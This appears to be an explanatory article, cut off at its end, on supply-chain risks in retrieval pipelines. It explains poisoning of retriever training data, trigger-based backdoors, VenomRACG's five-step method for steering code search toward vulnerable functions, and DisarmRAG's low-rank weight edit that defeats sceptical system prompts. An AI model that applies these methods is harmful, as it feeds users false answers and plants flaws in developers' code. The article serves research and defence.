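# Supply-chain risks in embedding models and document parsers: backdoors, substitution and provenance checks

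## How a document becomes a search result, and which parts come from third parties

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents, the corpus, and passes the best-matching passages to a language model, which writes the answer. Organisations use it so that a chatbot can answer from manuals, contracts or case files that were not in the language model's training data. Few of them write the search software themselves. They typically take a parser (software that turns a PDF, Office or web file into plain text) from one outside project and an embedding model (a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers) from another, often by downloading both by name. Supply-chain risk here is the risk that one of these components arrives tampered with, replaced or faulty, while the search keeps returning results as usual.

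### From a file to an answer

Suppose a shop adds its returns policy, a three-page PDF, to the documents its help-desk chatbot searches. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into an offline phase, which prepares the documents, and an online phase, which runs for every question.

The offline phase starts with parsing. A PDF records characters and their positions on a page, so the parser has to work out the reading order, columns and tables before it can produce plain text. In an ordinary text pipeline, every later step uses that text rather than the PDF. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepDoc, MinerU and Docling among the recently prominent parsers. Such tools run their own neural networks to recognise page layout, so one parser can add several downloaded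 models to the pipeline.

A splitter then cuts the text into passages. Their length is a compromise because, as Mu and colleagues explain, a long passage blurs its central idea and a short one may split an idea in two. The embedding model turns each passage into a vector, also called an embedding. One popular model, bge-m3 from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has 568 million parameters and produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, according to the leaderboard of the embedding benchmark MTEB. The index stores these vectors, with pointers to the passages, arranged for fast search.

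The online phase begins when a customer types a question, such as "How long do I have to return a kettle?" The embedding model, called the retriever in this role, turns the question into a vector too. The index returns the k passages whose vectors are closest to it (top-k retrieval). Some systems then run a reranker, another model that scores each of these passages against the question more finely. The software pastes the selected passages into a prompt together with the question. Unless someone has set a minimum score, the search returns k passages for any question, even if the best match is poor. A damaged parser or model can therefore change the list of passages without triggering an error message.

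### The scoring rule

The ranking comes from one short formula:

s(q, d) = sim(f(q), g(d))

Here q is the question, d is a passage, f is the network that embeds questions and g is the network that embeds passages. Many embedding models use a single network for both. The function sim measures how close two vectors are, usually by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. If every vector has length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product, which is why the model page for FuriosaAI's *bge-m3*, a third-party version of the BAAI model, describes the two as equal for its vectors.

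To illustrate the rule in two dimensions, suppose the customer's question has the vector f(q) = (0.8, 0.6) and the corpus holds three passages.

| Passage | Vector g(d) | Score s(q, d) |
|---|---|---|
| A: "We accept returns within 30 days." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| B: "Refunds take five working days." | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.224 + 0.576 = 0.80 |
| C: "Descale your kettle every month." | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 |

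With k = 2, the language model receives passages A and B but not C. If someone alters the embedding model so that C gets the vector (0.8, 0.6), C's score rises to 1.00, which puts it first and drops B from the list. The text of all three passages has not changed, so a person who reads through the corpus will find nothing wrong.

### How training sets the vectors

Developers do not choose these vectors by hand. They collect pairs of a question and a passage that belong together, and train the network to give each pair a high score and mismatched pairs a low one. This is contrastive training, and its usual loss function (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

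L = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s(q, dⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here d⁺ is the matching passage and the dⱼ⁻ are non-matching passages, often those that belong to other questions in the same training batch. The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how much differences in score matter. The fraction inside the logarithm, p, lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the match's score rises above those of the non-matches.

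In the kettle example, with τ = 0.1 and A as the match, p is 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. Training then raises the matching pair's score with a gradient of size (1 − p)/τ, here about 1.7, and lowers each rival's score in proportion to its share of the sum. Nearly all of the reduction falls on B, the close competitor, because C's score is already so low.

If C is labelled as the match instead, the fraction p falls to 0.0009, the loss rises to about 7, and the upward pull on C is roughly 10, six times the pull that A received. The formula has no term for whether a passage answers the question, so the label alone determines which passage is treated as the match. Whoever supplies the pairs therefore decides what counts as similar, and a few false pairs among many true ones can teach a false association through the same procedure. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026), an attack that edits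 a retriever to misbehave on chosen questions, uses a loss of this kind, with the target question and the attacker's own instruction as the "matching" pair.

### How much of this software comes from strangers

Most downloadable embedding models are hosted on Hugging Face, a public model hub where anyone can download a model by name and anyone with an account can upload one. It held 2,126,833 models on 1 October 2025 (Bourdois, 2025, *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*). By 1 December 2026 the number had passed 3 million, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's report on the company's own autumn review (凤凰网, 2026, *Hugging Face报告*).

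Text encoders, which are networks that turn text into vectors, make up over 45% of downloads from the hub's 50 most downloaded publishers, according to Bourdois, whose data date from 1 October 2025. Those publishers account for 80.22% of all downloads from the hub, so their text encoders make up about 36% of the total. Dai and colleagues use the 45% figure to show that a poisoned retriever could spread, but they present it as a share of all model downloads from the hub. The figure also includes older networks such as BERT, which people often use to classify text rather than search it.

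Friedman's newsletter analysis, *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, sorted a month of downloads by task for the 3,000 most downloaded models as of 9 July 2026. The labels usually given to embedding models and rerankers (sentence similarity, feature extraction and text ranking) made up 28.4% of those downloads, compared with 17.6% for text generation. One small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded 255.4 million times in 30 days.

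Hugging Face counts requests for certain files rather than users, Friedman explains, so an automated job can add to the 255 million total each time it starts and contacts the hub. These repeated requests matter more for security than the number of users, because a job that requests a model by name, without a version, will download whatever the publisher has put under that name since the last run.

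The 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads, according to *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026* (Hugging Face, 2026), so a bad release of one popular model would reach many users. Many other models are adaptations of popular ones. Dai and colleagues found more than 355 fine-tuned variants of bge-m3 alone, which other people had trained further for a particular language or subject, and 67 quantized variants, which store the weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. They also found at least 161 third-party variants of the multilingual-e5-large series. These counts date from November 2026 at the latest, when the paper appeared, and such numbers tend to grow.

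Some of the variants are popular. Dai and colleagues list a Korean version of bge-m3 with 85,492 downloads and two Spanish legal versions with about 75,000 each. A firm that searches Spanish contracts has good reason to prefer a model tuned on Spanish law to the original general-purpose model, but may know very little about who tuned it.

### What the attacker has to control

Research on RAG security has concentrated on the documents. In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants malicious text in the corpus while the parser and embedding model remain uncompromised. Mu and colleagues stress that the attacker needs only a way to get text into the knowledge base, not access to any model's weights. The text's vector must be close enough to the target question's to reach the top k results, and its wording must be persuasive enough to override the answer the language model would otherwise have given.

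The standard example is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker writes passages that support a false answer and, in the simpler version, adds the target question to each passage so that an uncompromised retriever ranks it high. Dai and colleagues ran that version against the language model GPT-4o mini and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted questions that got the attacker's answer. The rate was 91% with a prompt that asked only for brevity, and 44% with one that dropped that request and told the model to check the passages and use real-world knowledge.

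An attacker who compromises a component needs a different kind of access and gets a different kind of power.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What can stay honest | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus poisoning | Some text that the system will index, such as a public web page or a file in a shared folder | Parser and embedding model | In the planted documents |
| Compromised embedding model | The model's weights, or the name under which users fetch them | Parser and existing documents | In the model files and the rankings they produce |
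| Compromised parser | The parser's code, or that of a package it depends on | Documents and embedding model | In the parser's code, and sometimes in a gap between the file and the extracted text |

A real attack can fit more than one row. Dai and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes an edited retriever on a hub and waits for someone to adopt it, without breaking into the victim's servers. The same attacker may also contribute documents for that retriever to find. If a legitimate parser has a flaw, a specially built document may be enough to take it over.

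The repairs also differ. Deleting the planted passages fixes corpus poisoning. A bad embedding model must be replaced, which means embedding the entire corpus again, because a different model generally maps the same text to different vectors.

Published threat models do not always cover the lower two rows. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, catalogued attacks from 43 publications and separated document intake from preprocessing and indexing. They argue that outsiders' material enters at intake, and that the other two steps are internal and have no direct attack surface, though an attacker can still reach them through upstream input. This holds for hostile documents, but not when the preprocessing and indexing software is itself downloaded from outside. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of web security,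 counts pre-trained models, embedding services and vector databases among the external components of a language-model system. That classification is more accurate for a team that downloads its parser and retriever from public sites.

### Three questions to ask of a component

A user can check whether a downloaded file is the intended one by its hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. Changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 hexadecimal characters for a file of any size. Hashes also make version pinning possible, which means requesting one exact version instead of a name or "latest". The file page of BAAI's *bge-m3* lists 39 saved changes, the newest labeled 5617a9f, which is the beginning of a hash. A user who pins the full hash keeps getting the same files even if BAAI, or somebody who has stolen BAAI's password,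 uploads others.

A matching hash proves only that a file is identical to the one used to compute the expected hash. The expected hash has to come from a place that the attacker could not also rewrite. If the version a team pinned was already bad, pinning keeps that bad version in use.

Inspecting a model's files is of little help in finding out who made them or what they were made from. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes model files as large, opaque and hard to inspect, and a person who opens a file of 568 million numbers cannot read the training data off them. Someone has to state the origin, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. The survey's list of defences includes signatures, which tie exact files to the holder of a key, and provenance labels, which record origin. The information the hub shows by default is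 weaker evidence. FuriosaAI's page gives BAAI's bge-m3 as its base model, but publishers can fill in that field themselves, and a dishonest publisher could make the same entry.

Developers usually use public benchmarks to check how the files behave. BEIR, which Thakur and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how well a retriever searches collections it has not trained on, from scientific papers to questions about finance. Its main score, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. A simpler measure, recall@k, is the share of the relevant passages that appear in the top k results. MTEB, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds other tasks such as classification and clustering, and its results appear on a public leaderboard that many developers use to choose a model.

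Benchmark scores are averages over fixed questions, so they can miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Failing completely on one question in a 1,000-question test lowers the score by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the test probably doesn't include the attacker's question anyway. The retriever that Dai and colleagues edited scored within 1% of the original on the BEIR benchmark.

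Comparing a variant with its original on the user's own questions is a more informative test, though how informative depends on the variant. A quantized copy should rank passages almost exactly as the original does, so a large disagreement on any question is worth investigating. A fine-tuned model is supposed to rank passages differently, so the same disagreement may be the improvement the user wanted.

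## Backdoors planted by fine-tuning: from question answering to code search

Fine-tuning helps an attacker hide a backdoor because users expect a tuned retriever to behave differently from the original. Since 2024, several research groups have tested such attacks by altering some of the question-passage pairs in the training data, training with the usual contrastive loss, and measuring how often chosen questions then retrieved chosen documents.

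### One document for a whole topic

*Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) uses an entire topic as the trigger. Clop and Teglia wanted every question about Alzheimer's disease to retrieve one planted document, which instructs the language model to add a link to its answer, and, in a second test, every question about nutrition to retrieve an advertisement for a meal-delivery service.

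Their attacker gives the victim a fine-tuning dataset and a document collection that contains the hostile document. The dataset mixes genuine pairs with pairs that match a question on the chosen topic to the hostile document, in a proportion that Clop and Teglia do not state. The victim installs the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean model (GTE-large-en-v1.5 in the experiment) on this data. Checking the downloaded model's hash or signature would not reveal the attack, because that model is clean. The victim would have had to check where the dataset came from.

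This training changes only the network that embeds questions and leaves the network that embeds documents frozen. It therefore moves questions about Alzheimer's towards the hostile document's vector but leaves every vector in the index unchanged. A team that re-embedded its corpus and compared the vectors would find no difference.

For comparison, Clop and Teglia also tested corpus poisoning alone, using planted documents about the topic and a retriever that had no backdoor. They used NFCorpus, a medical collection of 3,633 documents, and HotpotQA, which has more than 5 million. The table gives the share of on-topic questions for which a planted document was among the top k results.

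| Topic and collection | Corpus poisoning, k = 1 | Corpus poisoning, k = 20 | Backdoor, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, NFCorpus | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's, HotpotQA | 17% | 91% | 99% |
| Nutrition, NFCorpus | 14% | 46% | 97% |
| Nutrition, HotpotQA | 6% | 44% | 98% |

If the language model receives twenty passages, an attacker targeting questions about Alzheimer's hardly needs the backdoor, because those questions share a keyword that a planted document can repeat. The backdoor makes a large difference for questions about nutrition, which share no such keyword.

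The attack works only if the retriever returns the document and the language model follows the instructions in it. With five passages from NFCorpus, Llama-3-8B added the link for 99% of the Alzheimer's questions and Vicuna-7B for 35%. Both are small models from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The retrieval results depend less on the choice of language model.

Ordinary quality checks would have suggested to the victim that fine-tuning had improved the model. On NFCorpus, the share of unrelated questions with a relevant first result was 48% before fine-tuning, 52% after clean fine-tuning, and 51% or 52% after poisoned fine-tuning.

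### Several triggers in one retriever

*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) puts several backdoors into one retriever. Some triggers are odd strings that only the attacker would type, such as "cf", and others are ordinary phrases that any user might type, such as "Can you tell me?". When a query contains a trigger, the retriever returns passages that name Jordan for "who" questions, China for "where" questions and 2024 for "when" questions.

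Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to write five planted passages for each poisoned question. In the published example, the question is where the next Olympic Games will take place, and one passage claims that China stepped in after the original host withdrew. For Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, they poisoned 1,200 training questions (2.0%) and added 6,000 passages to a corpus of about 5.2 million. Across their four question-answering datasets, they poisoned 2.0% to 6.2% of the questions, and the planted passages made up 0.1% to 1.7% of the corpus. In two further tests, on social bias and on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training), they poisoned half of the questions, so the results are weak evidence about a hidden attack.

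On Natural Questions, Vicuna gave the attacker's answer 90.0% of the time with the odd strings and 89.0% with the ordinary phrases. The rates fell to 75.0% and 60.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. The backdoors had little effect on accuracy for normal questions. On Natural Questions, Vicuna answered 42.0% correctly with the clean system, and 39.3% and 43.8% with the two backdoored ones.

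It is unclear how much of this success comes from the retriever. The clean system gave the attacker's answer 5.0% of the time, but it had neither the backdoor nor the planted passages. GPT-4 had written those passages to fit the test questions, and the PoisonedRAG experiments showed that a retriever without a backdoor can find such passages. Some of the 90% may therefore come from ordinary corpus poisoning.

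### Grammatical errors as the trigger

In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) use grammatical errors as the trigger, so users can set off the backdoor by accident. Their retriever works normally for correct English, but when a question contains grammatical errors, it tends to retrieve planted passages that also contain errors, whatever their subject. In one example, adding two small mistakes to a question about the height of the actor who plays Hagrid in the Harry Potter films makes the retriever return an advertisement for a skirt.

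Long and colleagues collected 27 types of error from essays by learners of English and reproduced them at roughly their natural frequencies. They inserted errors into both the question and the passage in 20% of the training pairs. Each passage still answers its question, so a reviewer who checks whether the pairs match will approve all of them. But the model also learns to match questions that contain errors with passages that contain errors. The attacker then adds 10,000 passages with errors to a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, or 0.048%.

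Across five question-answering datasets, 8.8% to 52.2% of questions with errors had a planted passage in the top five results, compared with 0.3% to 1.5% of questions without errors. The retriever's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an honest model's. A separate test with another retriever, Contriever, included a control that TrojanRAG lacks, measuring how often an honest model retrieves planted passages. For questions with errors, planted passages reached the top ten 3.5% of the time with the honest Contriever and 15.9% with the backdoored one, so the training made a difference, but the attack still failed for most questions.

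The victim's own training choices can strengthen the backdoor. Developers often train with "hard negatives", non-matching passages that resemble the right answer without containing it, because these improve accuracy. On the WebQuestions dataset, planted passages reached the top five for 3.5% of questions with errors when all non-matches came from the same training batch, 12.5% with a mixture, and 59.9% with hard negatives alone. A batch contains other poisoned passages, and the loss pushes the question away from them, which partly undoes the learned association between errors in questions and errors in passages. Hard negatives come almost entirely from clean text, so errors reliably distinguish the matching passage. Training with hard negatives alone also made the backdoor easiest to notice, because the model returned planted passages for 14.5% of questions without errors.

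The researchers could not find the planted passages by looking for text to which the language model GPT-2 assigned a low probability. Rewriting the questions did work in a smaller test, where ChatGPT paraphrased each question before the search and the share of questions with a planted passage in the top five results fell from 6.6% to 0.1%. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because a developer would have to foresee the attack, and because a paraphrase can change what the user meant. The first objection seems too strong, since a system that already rewrites questions for clarity would get the protection without its developer planning for it.

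### How to train a code search that prefers flawed code

Programmers use retrieval too. In retrieval-augmented code generation, a developer describes a function in English, the retriever searches a code collection for similar functions, and a language model uses them as examples for new code. A security flaw in an example can end up in the developer's program.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, study an attacker who publishes a tuned retriever on a model hub as an improved version of a standard one. They start from CodeBERT, a network trained on both English and program code, and tune it on the 412,178 training pairs in the Python part of CodeSearchNet, a public dataset of functions with their descriptions. Their method, VenomRACG, has five steps.

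1. The attacker picks a target word that is common in requests. Li and colleagues tested "given", "file" and "get", which occur in 7.8%, 6.3% and 8.0% of the queries.
2. The attacker picks a trigger for the code, a name that ordinary Python functions rarely contain. For "file" it was "obos".
3. In every training pair whose description contains "file", the attacker renames one variable in the function to "obos". If there is no suitable variable, the function's own name gets the addition.
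4. The attacker fine-tunes CodeBERT on the altered and the untouched pairs together.
5. The attacker adds a few functions with real security flaws, each with a variable named "obos", to the code collection that the victim will search.

The training set after the third step is

D_train = (D_clean \ D_target) ∪ D′_target

where D_clean is the original dataset, D_target is the part of it with the target word, and D′_target is that part after the renaming. No original "file" pair remains, so the model never sees a request with "file" matched to code without "obos". If the word is as common in the training data as in the queries, this means about 26,000 altered pairs. None of them contains a planted flaw. The altered functions still do what their descriptions promise, and the flawed code appears only in the last step.

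CodeBERT learns the association in the fourth step. It trains on batches of 64 pairs, and the loss falls when it scores the right function above the other 63. Because "file" appears in about 6% of descriptions, only about four functions in a batch contain "obos" on average. For a request with "file", the presence of "obos" therefore rules out nearly all the wrong answers, whatever the code does. Training can easily reduce the loss by raising the score whenever the two words occur together. The unmodified pairs, more than nine in ten, keep the search accurate for other requests.

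The attack's success depends heavily on which variable the attacker renames in the training data. When Li and colleagues replaced the variable whose renaming changed the function's vector most, planted functions reached the top ten for 63.7% of "file" requests, compared with 28.2% when they replaced the variable most similar to the trigger. They argue that the meaning of the code could not account for such a large change in the vector, so the model had to learn the link to the trigger directly.

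### How often the flawed code got through

The code collection in the experiment held the 22,176 functions in CodeSearchNet's test set. Li and colleagues added ten vulnerable functions (less than 0.05% of the collection) from ReposVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities in open-source projects. In one setting the attacker could see the whole collection when choosing the ten, and in the other had only other public code as a guide.

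The first two columns of results below show how often a planted function reached the top five or top ten for requests containing the target word. The third shows the share of GPT-4o's programs that an automated judge rated vulnerable. The last shows the same share under BadCode, an older backdoor whose planted functions reached the top ten for at most 4% of requests.

| Target word | Attacker sees the collection | Top five | Top ten | Vulnerable programs | Same, under BadCode |
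|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | yes | 36.6% | 51.2% | 36.0% | 21.2% |
| given | no | 51.3% | 66.1% | 41.4% | 20.7% |
| file | yes | 50.0% | 63.7% | 39.3% | 21.8% |
| file | no | 39.4% | 55.8% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| get | yes | 38.6% | 51.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| get | no | 42.1% | 53.5% | 29.5% | 24.5% |

Being able to see the collection did not consistently help the attacker. The highest top-five figure, 51.3%, came from an attacker who could not see it, although the paper's introduction attributes that figure to the attacker who could see it.

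Li and colleagues did not test the planted functions with a retriever that had no backdoor. BadCode's results partly fill this gap, because its flawed functions also contain a trigger but hardly ever rank high. The new method's results therefore probably come from the retriever and not from the flawed code itself.

Comparing the finished programs with those written without any attack overstates the backdoor's effect. Without an attack, the judge rated 17.6% of GPT-4o's programs vulnerable and 7.6% of those from DeepSeek-R1, the other language model in the test. Under BadCode, the DeepSeek rate was between 18% and 23%, even though the planted code almost never reached the model. Something else must account for that rise, perhaps a difference in the requests, since the rates under attack cover only those with a target word. BadCode is therefore the fairer baseline, and compared with it, the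 working backdoor adds between 4 and 21 percentage points, depending on the target word, the setting and the language model.

The judge, DeepSeek-R1 itself, adds more uncertainty. Two human reviewers checked 100 of GPT-4o's programs. The judge had flagged 71.2% of those they considered vulnerable, but also 22.9% of those they considered safe. A baseline of around 20% could consist largely of false alarms, so the differences between attacks are more reliable than the absolute rates.

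For requests without the target word, the backdoored retrievers did better than the clean one. Li and colleagues used the mean reciprocal rank, which scores each request 1 if the correct function ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the scores. The clean retriever scored 0.614 and the backdoored ones between 0.657 and 0.669. A developer who compared them on general accuracy would pick a backdoored one.

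### What the detectors found

Li and colleagues tried three detectors. Activation Clustering sorts the retriever's vectors into groups and looks for one that might consist of poisoned samples. Spectral Signature looks for vectors that lie unusually far from the rest along the main directions of variation. KillBadCode searches the code itself for improbable words.

Spectral Signature found none of the planted functions. Activation Clustering flagged between 55% and 75% of them, depending on the target word, and KillBadCode between 55% and 70%. The researchers describe their attack as very hard to detect, but these numbers alone do not support that claim. For the word "get", Activation Clustering flagged a larger share of their functions than of those planted by older attacks. But they report how many planted functions each detector flagged and not how many clean ones, so a detector could have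 a high detection rate because it flags most functions, planted or not.

A further check showed that KillBadCode flagged exactly the same words in a collection with nothing planted in it, and none of those words was a trigger. It had removed planted functions only because they happened to contain harmless words that it flagged.

An ordinary vulnerability scanner may not do much better. In the comparison with the human reviewers, the widely used Python scanner Bandit found 21.2% of the vulnerable programs. GPT-4o had written those programs, but a scan of the code collection would have to find similar flaws.

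Version pinning and signatures do not help here either, because the attacker is the publisher. A provenance record might help if it included a hash of the training data, since the altered CodeSearchNet would have a different hash from the public one. But the attacker could put the public dataset's hash in the record, so the user would need a statement from someone who had watched or repeated the training.

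### Triggers in the question and triggers in the document

Every one of these backdoors reacts to something in the question. In the last two, the planted document must carry a mark as well.

| In the question | In the planted document | Training data poisoned | Documents planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A topic, such as nutrition | No mark; training used this very document | Not stated | 1 |
| A string or phrase, such as "cf" | No mark; training used these very passages | 2.0–6.2% | 900 to 9,000 (0.1–1.7%) |
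| Grammatical errors | Grammatical errors | 20% | 10,000 (0.048%) |
| A common word, such as "file" | A rare name, such as "obos" | Every pair with the word, about 6–8% | 10 (0.045%) |

A backdoor without a mark can be very accurate (97% to 100% in Clop and Teglia's test) because training aims at one known vector. But to change the message, an attacker must keep the new text close to that vector or train again. With a mark, the attacker can write new documents on any subject months after the model's release, and the same retriever will rank them highly. The mark does leave evidence in the corpus, although a variable with an odd name is weak evidence.

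The trigger in the question determines who sets off the attack. Clop and Teglia argue that an attacker has little to gain from a trigger that only the attacker types, which is convincing for a help-desk chatbot. Cheng and colleagues consider another use, where the attacker deliberately produces false output to spread it, or distorts statistics that somebody compiles with the system. Far more people will set off a trigger that is a common word or a common mistake, but testers are also more likely to run into the backdoor. Anyone who tries twenty requests with "file" will probably see planted code, though they may not recognise it.

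Some backdoors have no single trigger word to find. *Your RAG is Unfair*, by Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, describes a backdoor that links groups of people to social biases rather than one trigger to one target.

The two sides also need different defences. Paraphrasing removes grammatical errors from a question, but a paraphrased request about files will usually still contain the word "file". For code, replacing all variable names with neutral ones before embedding would make more sense, because it would erase a mark like "obos". Li and colleagues did not test this, and it might make ordinary search worse, since good variable names help explain what code does.

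A retriever can react to a trigger even when no one has tampered with the model. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) separates backdoors that an attacker trains into a model from those that work through planted documents alone. *Phantom* (2024) describes an attack of the second kind, in which the planted document is worded so that an unmodified retriever returns it only for questions containing a particular phrase, such as "LeBron James". An operator can tell the two apart by embedding the corpus with a trusted model and repeating the question. If the search still returns the planted document, the document caused the reaction.

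### The attacker also has to reach the corpus

All four backdoors do nothing harmful until a hostile document is in the corpus. The attacker must therefore get a victim to adopt the model or training data, and then get documents into the collection that the same victim searches. Clop and Teglia say that this requirement limits the feasibility of the grammar attack. Their own attack avoids the second step only by assuming that the victim also accepts a document collection from the attacker.

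The second step is harder with some corpora than others. Li and colleagues note that code collections often come from public sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where anyone can post. An attacker who has published a retriever on a hub may not know who uses it, but can post flawed functions widely and wait for somebody's collection to include them. A law firm that searches only its own contracts is much harder to reach, and a backdoored retriever might run there for years without effect. Many corpora fall in between, such as a help desk's index of customer emails, which strangers add to every day.

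The number of planted functions also matters. For the word "file", a planted function reached the top five for 12.2% of requests when there was one, 50.0% when there were ten and 82.7% when there were a hundred, in a corpus with only 22,176 legitimate functions. Long and colleagues planted almost the same share as ten functions represent here, but in their corpus of 21 million passages that meant 10,000 documents. Nobody has shown that ten functions would be enough in a collection of millions, and posting thousands of flawed functions without attracting attention is harder than posting ten.

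A team can also freeze its data, meaning it stops adding documents. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* criticises earlier planted-passage attacks because they depend on knowing the user's question, so simple measures such as a freeze defeat them. The criticism applies less well to these backdoors, because the attacker chooses the trigger in advance and can plant the documents before anyone asks a question. A freeze helps only if it comes before the planting.

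The need for planted documents gives little protection to a team that cannot control what enters its corpus. Other teams could use it to test for a backdoor, by running the new retriever on a small, trusted collection and comparing it with the original model topic by topic. If training has moved all questions about nutrition towards one hostile document and that document is missing, the retriever will probably return whatever lies nearby, and its results on nutrition will be poor even if the overall average looks healthy. None of these research groups tried this test. It is less promising for a backdoor that relies on a mark in the document, because a relevant document can still rank first when the collection contains no marked ones.

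Deleting the planted documents stops the harm for now, but the backdoor remains in the retriever. If the backdoor responds to a mark such as "obos", the next marked document to enter the corpus will restart the attack.

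## An embedding model edited to misbehave on chosen questions

Planted passages cause harm only if the language model relies on them. Dai and colleagues found that a sentence or two in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) makes this much less likely. They designed DisarmRAG, an attack on the retriever, to get around this defense.

### Language models that check what they read

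Dai and colleagues first tested five earlier corpus-poisoning attacks. They report an average success rate of 82.3% when the prompt asked only for a short answer, and 22.3% when it told the language model to check the passages and use real-world knowledge. They call the model's ability to reject a planted falsehood "self-correction".

The full results, for five language models, show a large drop, but not exactly that drop. The 82.3% matches the average for the three strongest attacks, which falls to 26.1% under the cautious prompt. Over all five attacks, the average falls from 73.6% to 22.9%. When the prompt asks for neither a short answer nor caution, the average is 56.0%, so part of the drop comes from starting with a prompt that asks for a short answer, which makes these models easier to fool.

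Newer language models still often repeat false answers from planted documents unless the prompt tells them to be sceptical. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) planted a single document of at most 100 words per question. GPT-5.2 repeated the false answer for 91% to 99% of questions when the document was a blunt, instruction-style text, and for 14% to 23% when the prompt added sceptical instructions. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the study counted any response that contained the false answer, even if the response rejected it.

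### How the edit works

An attacker could try to switch off self-correction by planting another text that contains an instruction to trust the other passages. That instruction is unrelated to kettles or returns policies, so an unmodified retriever ranks it far down the list. Adding machine-chosen tokens can move its vector closer to the question's, but this turns the text into gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. In tests by Dai and colleagues, normal text had a perplexity of 35, while an instruction altered in this way by GASLITE, an older attack, had a perplexity of 2,818.

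DisarmRAG keeps the instruction readable and changes the retriever instead. The instruction's wording came from an automated search that tested candidates against protective prompts over several rounds.

The change itself is a case of model editing, which alters a trained network's response to a few inputs through a small, calculated change to its weights. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the edited matrix is

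W′ = W + UVᵀ

where U has m rows, V has n rows, and both have only r columns, with r much smaller than m and n. This is called a low-rank edit. A matrix of 768 by 768 has 589,824 entries, but with r = 1 just 1,536 numbers determine the whole change. For an input x, the edited layer produces Wx + U(Vᵀx). If Vᵀx is zero, the output is the same as before, so the edit can act strongly on a few inputs and hardly at all on others.

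A second network, the editor, calculates U and V. Dai and colleagues trained it on 100 examples built from public datasets, with the loss

L = L_ct + λ · L_reg

The contrastive term L_ct has the same form as the loss used to train retrievers. It raises the score between the chosen question and the attacker's instruction above two others: the score between that question and a harmless instruction of similar meaning, and the score between the attacker's instruction and some other question. Without these comparisons, the edit could bring the question and the instruction together by giving many texts nearly the same vector.

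The term L_reg holds question vectors where they were:

L_reg = (1 − q · q′) + (1 − n · n′)

Here q and q′ are the chosen question's vectors before and after the edit, and n and n′ are the other question's. For vectors of length 1, each bracket is zero if the edit has not changed the vector. The weight λ sets how much this term counts.

L_reg restrains the chosen question as well as the ordinary one, so the edit mostly has to move the instruction. In the kettle example, the question is at (0.8, 0.6), and an unrelated instruction at (0.6, −0.8) scores 0 against it. If the edit moves the instruction to (0.8, 0.6), the instruction scores 1.00 and ranks first, while the passage about returns still scores 0.96 and ranks second. Dai and colleagues chose to move the instruction because ordinary search depends on users' questions staying in place, whereas nobody searches for the attacker's instruction.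 Clop and Teglia's backdoor instead moved the questions and left the document vectors unchanged.

### Why full fine-tuning is easier to notice

Dai and colleagues compared their edit with cruder ways of teaching the same association to Contriever, a widely studied open retriever. The table shows the change in recall@100, in percentage points, on three collections from the BEIR benchmark.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | FEVER |
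|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Contriever (recall) | 77.3% | 70.6% | 93.6% |
| DisarmRAG's edit | −1.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| The same edit without L_reg | −67.2 | −63.9 | −59.1 |
| Direct fine-tuning | −73.5 | −69.5 | −77.1 |

Fine-tuning can change every weight, and every text passes through those weights. If the loss covers only the attacker's pairs, nothing stops the other vectors from drifting, and the search stops working for everyone. More surprisingly, a low-rank edit without L_reg does almost as much damage (third row), so the edit is hard to notice mainly because L_reg holds the questions in place, and much less because the edit is small.

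This is a weak form of fine-tuning, though. A version trained with a contrastive loss lost 10 to 21 points of recall, which is far less but still easy to notice. To plant their backdoors, Clop and Teglia, like Li and colleagues, mixed false pairs with many genuine ones, and their retrievers scored as well as clean ones or better. Full fine-tuning is easy to notice when the attacker uses too little genuine training data.

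### How often the attack succeeded

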